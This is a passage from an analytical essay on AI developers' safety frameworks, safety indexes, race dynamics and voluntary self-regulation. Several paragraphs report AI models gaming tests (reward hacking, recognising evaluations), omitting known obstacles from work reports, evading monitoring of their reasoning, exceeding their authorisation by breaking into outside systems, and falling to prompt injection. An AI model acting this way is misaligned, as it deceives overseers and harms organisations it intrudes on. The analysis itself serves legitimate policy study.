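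xAI has published a safety framework and received a D for it, only slightly better than the D− that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received without one. The reviewers gave those two companies some credit for having dedicated safety teams. They marked xAI down because it had not defined who had the authority to act when a model crossed a threshold.

Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had run more internal and external evaluations and described threats in more detail. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and for the first time since the index began, the company did not answer the institute's survey.

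xAI's fall may be partly due to a change in the index. The institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, to a domain in which xAI received an F. The reviewers criticised xAI in that domain over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors.

Meta's rise is also weaker evidence of institutionalisation than it looks. The reviewers noticed a change in the company's attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle, and nobody yet knows whether the improvement would last through another one.

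The index comes closest to measuring practice in its risk assessment domain, which covers the tests companies have run on their current flagship models. Companies with a framework scored higher in this domain than those without one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while all four companies without a framework received an F. But no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time.

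SaferAI supplied the indicators and some of the evidence for the index's framework domain, though the institute's reviewers did their own grading. The two studies are therefore not independent, and the similar order of companies in that domain only weakly confirms SaferAI's results.

Some indicators don't measure institutions. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's survey (only five of the nine did) and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a company with an excellent release committee could do neither.

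Comparing countries is harder still. Chinese developers must file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo security assessments before deployment, and the institute suggests that this may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary commitments. A measure based on voluntary documents may therefore underrate these developers. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the severe risks that safety frameworks address, so the law does not make up for a missing framework.

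### Developers without a framework

When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying document did not mention any safety tests, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out. The article said the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous and accepted that DeepSeek might have tested it in private, but argued that developers need tests to notice when a model does become dangerous. Testing matters more for an open-weight model because the developer cannot take it back once people have downloaded it.

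The developers without frameworks are no longer far behind in capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. At least for hacking, this weakens the earlier argument that a developer with weak safety institutions poses little risk of misuse while its models are much less capable.

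Z.ai has no safety framework, and its safeguards also appear weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation that put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind in safety. Part of the safety gap comes from the decision to release the weights, since a developer cannot enforce safeguards on copies that other people run.

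### Do better documents go with better practice?

SaferAI gives G42 38 per cent on governance and Google DeepMind only 12 per cent, though Google DeepMind scores higher on the other three groups of criteria. G42 ranks third overall because of its description of committees and audits.

There are reasons to doubt that G42 is more mature than Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, which has firm views on what a good framework contains, helped write G42's. Google DeepMind lost marks because version 3.0 of its framework refers only to an appropriate governance function, whereas an earlier version named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions. Outsiders can no longer check on the councils, which is a real loss, but the councils may still meet as before.

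The Future of Life Institute's reviewers placed Google DeepMind third of nine for governance. Their governance domain covers different things, mainly company structure and whistleblower protection, and their index does not include G42, so the two results do not contradict each other. They show that a developer can look weak or fairly strong depending on which part of governance a study examines.

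Stelling and colleagues also warn that ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies far from the frontier. They treat Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the frontier developers, and a company outside that group scores highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. A promise to halt development at a dangerous threshold has no immediate effect on a company whose models are nowhere near it, but it could force a frontier developer to give up its next product.

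The scores are consistent with this warning. The five frontier developers average 25 per cent overall and the other seven average 15 per cent, but in governance the frontier developers' median is 16 per cent and the others' is 21 per cent. A less cynical explanation is that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are large, established corporations used to describing committees and lines of responsibility, whether or not they expect to need them.

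A company's practice can also differ from its documents, and a study of the documents alone would miss the difference. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document on the model's tests and risks, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looks reasonable, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

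Developers can also be compared by how their models behave. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. iAfrica reported that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases, two Anthropic models in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

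The models ranked differently on prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model processes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

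These results only partly match the governance scores. OpenAI and Anthropic lead both the SaferAI study and the index, and their models took the top seven places on reward hacking. xAI did badly on reward hacking and has an F for governance. But Google had the best result on one test and a very poor one on the other. Nvidia has an above-average governance score and SaferAI's highest mark for building awareness of risk into daily work, yet its model was the easiest to manipulate.

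Such a mismatch does not prove that governance has no effect. The tracker scores individual models, and Google's two results come from different models. Nvidia's model is open-weight, and open-weight models generally did worse. Customers also dislike software that cheats or obeys strangers, so even a company with no safety institutions has commercial reasons to fix both faults. Frameworks mainly concern rarer and more severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. The tracker found that models' safeguards against these harms weaken under sustained pressure.

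Gray Swan is also not fully independent of the developers it evaluates. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and the poor results it reported for Google, xAI and Nvidia suggest it doesn't simply favor its clients and partners.

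Familiarity with the tests may be a bigger problem than favouritism. Gray Swan (2026) advertises that its benchmarks are part of the safety evaluations that leading developers run before release. Developers that have practised on similar tests may score higher than those new to them, even if their models are no safer in use.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. The newer model's very low rate of reward hacking may therefore be partly due to its recognising the tests.

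### What would measure practice

An auditor could measure the difference directly by following a sample of releases from testing to decision, recording when the developer tested each model, what it found, who received the results, and whether the release changed. Suppose one developer tests 18 of 20 models before release, its safety committee objects to three, and its leaders overrule two of the objections. Another tests all five of its models, and its committee objects to two and prevails both times. The first developer might well have the longer safety framework, even though its committee is overruled more often.

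A committee that never objects may have safe models or may be timid, so the number of objections would need careful interpretation. A drill could help distinguish safety from timidity. An auditor could give a tester an invented result showing that a model helps novices make a weapon, and see whether it reaches someone who can stop the launch. At Brook, the result would have stopped at the tester's manager. Nvidia already promises drills, but for emergencies rather than release decisions.

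Some developers have promised outside checks that could provide part of this evidence. G42's framework commits it to annual external audits of compliance. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a review could show whether a committee met and received the right report, but not whether its decision was sound.

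With records of this kind, researchers could test whether companies with stronger frameworks behave more carefully, which Stelling and colleagues leave to further work. Comparing companies with each other would be a crude test, because with only twelve frameworks a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Following each company over time would be more informative, because it would show whether a company's conduct changes when it rewrites its framework.

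## How competition leads mature developers to weaken their commitments

A developer with strong safety institutions may still weaken its policy if rivals make it costly to follow. Suppose Aldgate, the careful developer in the earlier example, finds that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. It holds the model back for three months to build better filters. Brook releases a similar model immediately. Some of Aldgate's customers move to Brook, and Aldgate's investors ask why they left.

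The delay also prevents less harm than Aldgate expected, because an attacker can now use Brook's model. Aldgate's managers therefore doubt the delay's safety value and have a commercial reason to end it. They keep the safety framework but add an exception that lets Aldgate release a dangerous model if a rival has already released a similar one. Brook's release led to this change, although Brook never argued against the norm.

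The safety reason may be sincere and even correct, but it depends on two claims that Aldgate has a financial interest in believing. The first is that Brook's model is about as capable as Aldgate's. The second is that Aldgate's model would give attackers little extra help, for example by being cheaper or easier to use.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition. Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team can therefore get ahead by cutting precautions, but doing so makes disaster more likely if it wins.

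Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more the outcome depends on skill rather than on risk-taking. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The value of e ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

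In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so they choose s = μ/(en), or full safety if this is above 1.

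The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ = 2, which means the largest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
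| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call the last result surprising. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing settles for an average level of precaution. There are exceptions, such as when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Adding teams then makes the outcome safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up.

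The result about information doesn't settle whether developers should publish evaluations. It might count against publishing them, since a test for dangerous capabilities also reveals how good an AI system is. But a developer deciding whether it can risk being careful also needs to know how careful its rivals are, and the model doesn't cover cases where teams can observe that.

The model also has no variable for institutional maturity. Every team achieves exactly the safety level it chooses and gives up the same amount of speed for it. Brook could not achieve the level it chooses, because it has no one to carry out its policy. Suppose Aldgate's capability is 1.5 and Brook's is 1.0, and Brook cannot achieve a safety level above 0.2. Brook's score is then at least 0.8, so Aldgate has to keep its own safety below 0.7 to win. If outside help raised Brook's safety to 0.6, Brook's score would fall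 to 0.4, and Aldgate could take every precaution and still win.

An immature rival can thus limit a mature developer's safety even if it never wins the race, but only if the rival is close enough in capability. If Brook's capability were 0.5, its score could not exceed 0.5 even with no precautions, and Aldgate could choose a safety level of almost 1 without losing.

Real competition also continues after the first success. Several developers sell models at the same time, and models from developers that fall behind can also do harm. Developers release new models every few months and can react to what others did last time, so one company's decision to abandon a norm can affect whether the others keep it.

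### How one departure can spread

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained sudden changes in crowds by assuming that each person joins in once enough others have. The same reasoning applies to keeping a norm. Suppose each of five developers keeps a norm only if at least a certain number of the others do, and call that number its threshold. A developer with a threshold of 0 keeps the norm whatever the others do, and one with a threshold of 4 keeps it only if all the others do.

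If the thresholds are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 4, all five developers can keep the norm, because each sees four others keeping it. Suppose one of the developers with a threshold of 4 abandons it, perhaps because it has a new chief executive. The other developer with a threshold of 4 now sees only three others keeping the norm, so it abandons the norm too. The developer with a threshold of 3 then sees only two others and does the same. The developer with a threshold of 2 is left with only one other, so it also abandons the norm, and only the developer with a threshold of 0 still keeps it.

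Small differences in the thresholds can prevent this. If five developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the one with a threshold of 4 abandons the norm, the rest stay, because each still sees three others keeping it and none needs more than three. But if the developer with a threshold of 0 leaves, the one with a threshold of 4 follows, then the one with 3, and so on until no one keeps the norm.

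| Thresholds | Threshold of the developer that leaves | Developers that still keep the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |

The developers in the last group all have the same threshold, which equals the average in the group with thresholds from 0 to 4. The last group can lose any two developers without further losses, but the group with unequal thresholds collapses if it loses its most committed member. A norm that depends on one unusually committed developer is therefore fragile, and the average threshold doesn't show this.

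A developer can also raise its threshold without leaving. Suppose the most committed member of the group with thresholds from 0 to 4 announces that it will keep the norm only if all the others do. Nothing changes at first, because all the others do keep it. But previously the rest of the group would have kept the norm if the least committed member left. Now that departure would end the norm, and no developer would be willing to restart it alone.

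The example is heavily simplified. Nobody can observe a company's threshold, and the company itself may not know it until a rival defects. The example also counts every developer equally, although losing a company with a leading model would probably matter more than losing a small one. But it shows why a conditional promise can weaken a norm before anyone breaks it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

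All four top-ranked developers have put a condition of this kind into their safety frameworks. The table compares the clauses in the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with those in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026.

| Developer | How the commitment depends on rivals | Limits on using the condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | It may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. | It must confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. |
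| Google DeepMind (2025) | Whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. | It gives no test for how many developers, or which. |
| Meta (February 2025) | Its strictest measures apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. | The comparison is part of the threshold, so Meta needs no separate exception. |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead or if all its capable rivals have strong safety measures. | Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision to go ahead that rests largely on comparison with rivals. |

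OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the four. It has to announce any change, so outsiders would know that it had lowered its safeguards. It also has to remain more protective than the rival, so it couldn't copy the worst developer. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and a standard slightly above that of the most careless rival could still be very low.

Judging a model by the risk it adds to what rivals have already released also lets the total risk keep rising while every developer follows its rule, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the models already on the market create a 2 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophe, and five developers each release a model that adds 1 percentage point, the most their rules allow. The risk rises to 7 per cent. An absolute limit of 3 per cent would have allowed only one of the five releases.

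Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that some of these four companies had cited their competitors when they loosened their pause pledges. They called the retreat a moving goalpost and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the reviewers' view of how much damage the changes did, but anyone can read the changes in the companies' documents.

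The same companies have said that they would support a pause if others joined in. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observes that each made this conditional on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that others could verify. In the threshold example, these developers would have thresholds of 3 or 4. None would have a threshold of 0, because none offered to stop first.

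### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's case is the best documented. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's original promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A footnote in later versions already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but this was an exception to a general duty to pause.

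Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limited the duty to pause to particular circumstances. Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It kept some protections unconditionally, including its existing filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

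An appendix sets out three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own measures are at least as good. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

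These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one capable rival is careless, which is when promises to pause are hardest to keep. They also do not cover a race in which Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are. The appendix concedes that Anthropic will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have opposite defaults when evidence about rivals is poor. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic is committed to delaying only if it has strong evidence that it is well ahead or that all its capable rivals are careful, so without that evidence it can go ahead.

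A capable rival with a nominal safety policy might be careful, but without records, audits or a working committee it would struggle to give Anthropic strong evidence of this. One such rival would be enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the other developers. A mature developer's commitment can therefore fail because a less mature rival cannot prove that it is safe, even if that rival has done nothing wrong.

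Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company might pause in other situations too, though Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. This wording does not promise a pause, so the addition moves the policy only slightly back towards the original.

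Other revisions had mixed effects. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic replaced its promise to show the unredacted reports to all regular staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees.

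The most important revisions may be to the definition of a highly capable model, since both promises to delay depend on it. In February, a model met the definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the definition required either that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that progress had doubled in speed for reasons that probably included automated research. If AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much, the doubling test isn't met. Anthropic says this threshold has been difficult to define in practice, which is plausible, but every change to it also changes when the company's promises to delay would apply.

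Critics object more to Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitments than to the new wording. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and so made trust and coordination harder, though he credits the company with admitting the change in advance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues more narrowly that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so from the start.

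### Why the leaders retreated

Anthropic's main explanation is a collective action problem. The company argued in version 3.0 that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Aldgate and Brook illustrate this process. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". There had been no pause during which a careless rival could take its customers, so Anthropic changed its policy in response to what it expected to happen.

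In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, mainly protection against theft of the model and filters to stop it from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to do this alone and at reasonable cost. But it doubted that any developer could meet the requirements of higher levels by itself. It cited a RAND report's conclusion that the strongest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, is not currently possible.

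It is also unclear whether the rivals Anthropic feared were the immature ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* recounts that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The companies that could go ahead fastest included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which rank just behind Anthropic on safety. The appendix likewise covers only competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model, so a weak developer far behind the frontier would not affect Anthropic's promises.

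Competition between mature developers could therefore have produced the retreat even without any immature developers. In the race model, two equally careful teams still cut their precautions if each knows that the other is close behind. However, a developer with immature institutions can still be a serious competitor. xAI, for example, has a failing grade for governance but has released models near the frontier. One such company might be enough to affect the others.

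Another explanation for weakened commitments, besides competition, is that methods for measuring risk are immature. Anthropic said its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

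The difficulty of measuring models would explain vaguer thresholds, but not why the promise to pause should depend on competitors. A developer with no rivals would have faced the same difficulty. Anthropic also says that it took precautions where it was uncertain, so ambiguity alone did not prevent it from acting.

Uncertain measurement and competition can, however, make each other worse. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports an explanation of the change from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. He said the old framework had put great pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding one could have forced a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.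 But the harder a capability is to measure, the more easily a company can conclude, without lying, that its model lacks it.

Gallagher describes a possible example at OpenAI. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as High in cybersecurity. According to a watchdog, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant the safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it admitted it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent body existed to settle the question before the release.

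Google had promised a new evaluation whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first answered that the older model's evaluations still applied, then said it had conducted additional ones. Both companies are leaders with well-staffed safety teams, which counts against the view that only immature developers bend the rules.

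Anthropic also gave political reasons, saying that governments had moved slowly and that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so its own policy had not prompted the wider action it had hoped for. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These two reasons overlap, because a law requiring every developer to pause at the same threshold would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

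Direct political pressure is a less convincing explanation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that, on the day Anthropic published the new policy, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. But those limits concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, not catastrophic risks in general. Anthropic refused to relax them and lost the contract. If it had simply been giving in to the government, it would more likely have dropped those limits.

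Expected competition at the frontier, with no law to restrain it, best explains the conditional promises because it is the only explanation that accounts for their reference to rivals. Weak measurement probably helped determine what Anthropic replaced the old thresholds with. Immature developers contributed if they were near the frontier or the leaders expected them to reach it. However, the evidence comes largely from the companies themselves, which have good reason to describe commercial decisions as coordination problems.

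### What the leaders gave up in 2026

Leading developers can restrain themselves despite competition. In the summer and autumn of 2026, they paused several times without their rivals doing the same. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some of its model development for two weeks after models it was testing broke into the Hugging Face platform. OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

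Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic also called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done.

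No law required these pauses, and they delayed the companies' work while rivals were free to continue. But both companies had strong reasons of their own to stop. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and by September the state of Alabama was investigating OpenAI. Pausing after such an incident protects the public, but it also protects the company from lawsuits and further embarrassment. A pause over a biological threshold, where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, would therefore be stronger evidence that a company will accept losses to protect others.

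OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only seven weeks after announcing that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training only recently, after cutting off its models' access to the internet. The internet restriction is a real change in practice, but it is harder to say whether the delay also produced a safer model.

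thezvi quotes OpenAI's own account of the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. This is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1, although the company's comparison is with GPT-6 and doesn't reveal whether the new model improved on the shelved one. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It was the first model that OpenAI had released outside the company at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

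The launch was aimed at another mature developer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a score 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost, and announces prices 20 per cent below those of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic was due to list its shares two days later. This does not prove that competition shortened OpenAI's pause, but OpenAI returned to the market with a strong commercial challenge to Anthropic, which ranks first on safety.

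On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and would begin the early training of its next model in January instead of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described "costly delays" and said no particular risk had prompted the six-week postponement. Anthropic would use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work, and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research its successors.

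The policy in force in July did not obviously require this delay. Anthropic was acting more cautiously than it had promised. It also kept working towards goals it had called non-binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters in October, almost three months early. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but it is some evidence that weaker wording does not always lead to weaker practice.

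Investors have not so far punished this caution as some critics predicted. Gallagher recounts that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Yet OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion within weeks of its pause, and Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion despite its earlier interruptions. These pauses tested investors only mildly, because all were brief and Anthropic announced its longest delay eleven days after the listing, when it already had the money.

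Rivals can also rely less on a voluntary pause than on a promise. A developer that will slow down only if others do needs to know in advance that they will, and for how long. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry should slow down. He asks for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, which would place part of the burden of caution on Anthropic's rivals too.

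## How nominal members weaken voluntary schemes

When a careless developer signs the same safety commitments as a careful one, outsiders may trust the careful developer's signature less. This can harm the careful developer even if the two companies sell to different markets, because the harm comes through the scheme they share.

### Three different faults

Weak members can damage a scheme through decoupling, free riding or adverse selection. The three often occur together, but they have different causes.

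The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan made decoupling a central idea in the study of organisations with *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them to, whether or not the structures help with the work. When a structure gets in the way, the organisation decouples the two, keeping the structure without letting it govern the work. It also avoids close inspection, and it may describe its goals in terms that make failure hard to see. A hospital, for example, can count the patients it treats instead of those it cures. An AI developer could report how many evaluations it ran without saying whether any of them changed a release. As the example of Brook showed, organisations can do this without acting in bad faith.

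A company free rides if it enjoys the benefits of other companies' caution, such as public trust or lighter regulation, without sharing the burden. It can do this by signing up to a scheme and doing nothing, or by not joining. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits of membership from outside. Even a company with no safety policy to decouple from its practice can free ride.

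Voluntary schemes can suffer from adverse selection, because a company with a poor record gains more from a respectable label than a trusted company does. If joining requires almost nothing, the companies that join may be worse on average than those that stay out. To detect this, researchers have to compare joiners with non-joiners at the time of joining, because members' later conduct may have changed for other reasons.

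### When membership stops paying

An example with invented numbers shows how nominal members could drive out mature ones. Suppose belonging to a safety scheme is worth 6 units times the share of members that are mature, because customers and regulators trust the scheme only as much as its members deserve. The burden of full compliance is 3 units, and that of nominal compliance is 0.5. For now, assume mature members always comply fully, since their own staff and committees would resist anything less.

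When four of a scheme's five members are mature, membership is worth 4.8 to each member. Each mature member gains 1.8 after subtracting the burden of compliance, so it stays. If five nominal members then join, only four of the ten members are mature and membership is worth 2.4. Each mature member now loses 0.6 by staying, so it leaves. The nominal members gain 1.9 each until the mature members leave, after which the label is worth nothing to anyone. Mature members break even when they make up exactly half the scheme.

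Inspections can make nominal membership unprofitable. At a reward of 4.8, a nominal member gains 4.3 after its small costs. If the scheme fines it 10 units whenever it is caught, and the chance of detection is p, its expected gain is 4.3 − 10p. This reaches zero at p = 0.43, and above that a developer that cannot comply fully does better to leave. A developer that can comply fully gains 1.8 by doing so, so it would switch from nominal to full compliance once p exceeds 0.25.

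Few voluntary schemes can impose such a fine. Their harshest penalty is usually expulsion, and in this example an expelled member loses only the 4.8 that membership was worth. The table shows the chance of detection needed in each case, with the reward held at 4.8.

| Penalty for nominal compliance | Full compliance pays better above | Leaving pays better above |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 10 units | 25% | 43% |
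| Expulsion only | 52% | 90% |

A scheme that can only expel members therefore has to catch about twice as many of them, and detection makes no difference if it never expels anyone.

The weakest assumption is that mature members always comply fully. Without it, even the small scheme is unstable. If one of its four mature members switched to nominal compliance, the value of membership would fall to 3.6, but that member would have 3.1 left instead of 1.8. In the scheme of ten, a mature member that switched would have 1.3 left, compared with zero if it left the scheme. Because a company that can quietly reduce its effort has little reason to resign, this version of the example suggests that weak members would turn strong members into nominal ones more often than they would drive them out.

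### The chemical industry's experiment

The best-studied scheme of this kind is Responsible Care, which the main trade association of the American chemical industry created in 1989 and made a condition of membership. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

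King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that chemical companies could easily comply with the Responsible Care codes in name only. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results a company should achieve. A firm could meet the requirement for continuing reductions in waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. One board member of the industry association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes.

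King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data on 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and measured the total against what they would expect from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. Firms that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members when the programme began, which is consistent with adverse selection, where poor performers join for cover. But large firms and firms with well-known names were also more likely to be members, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

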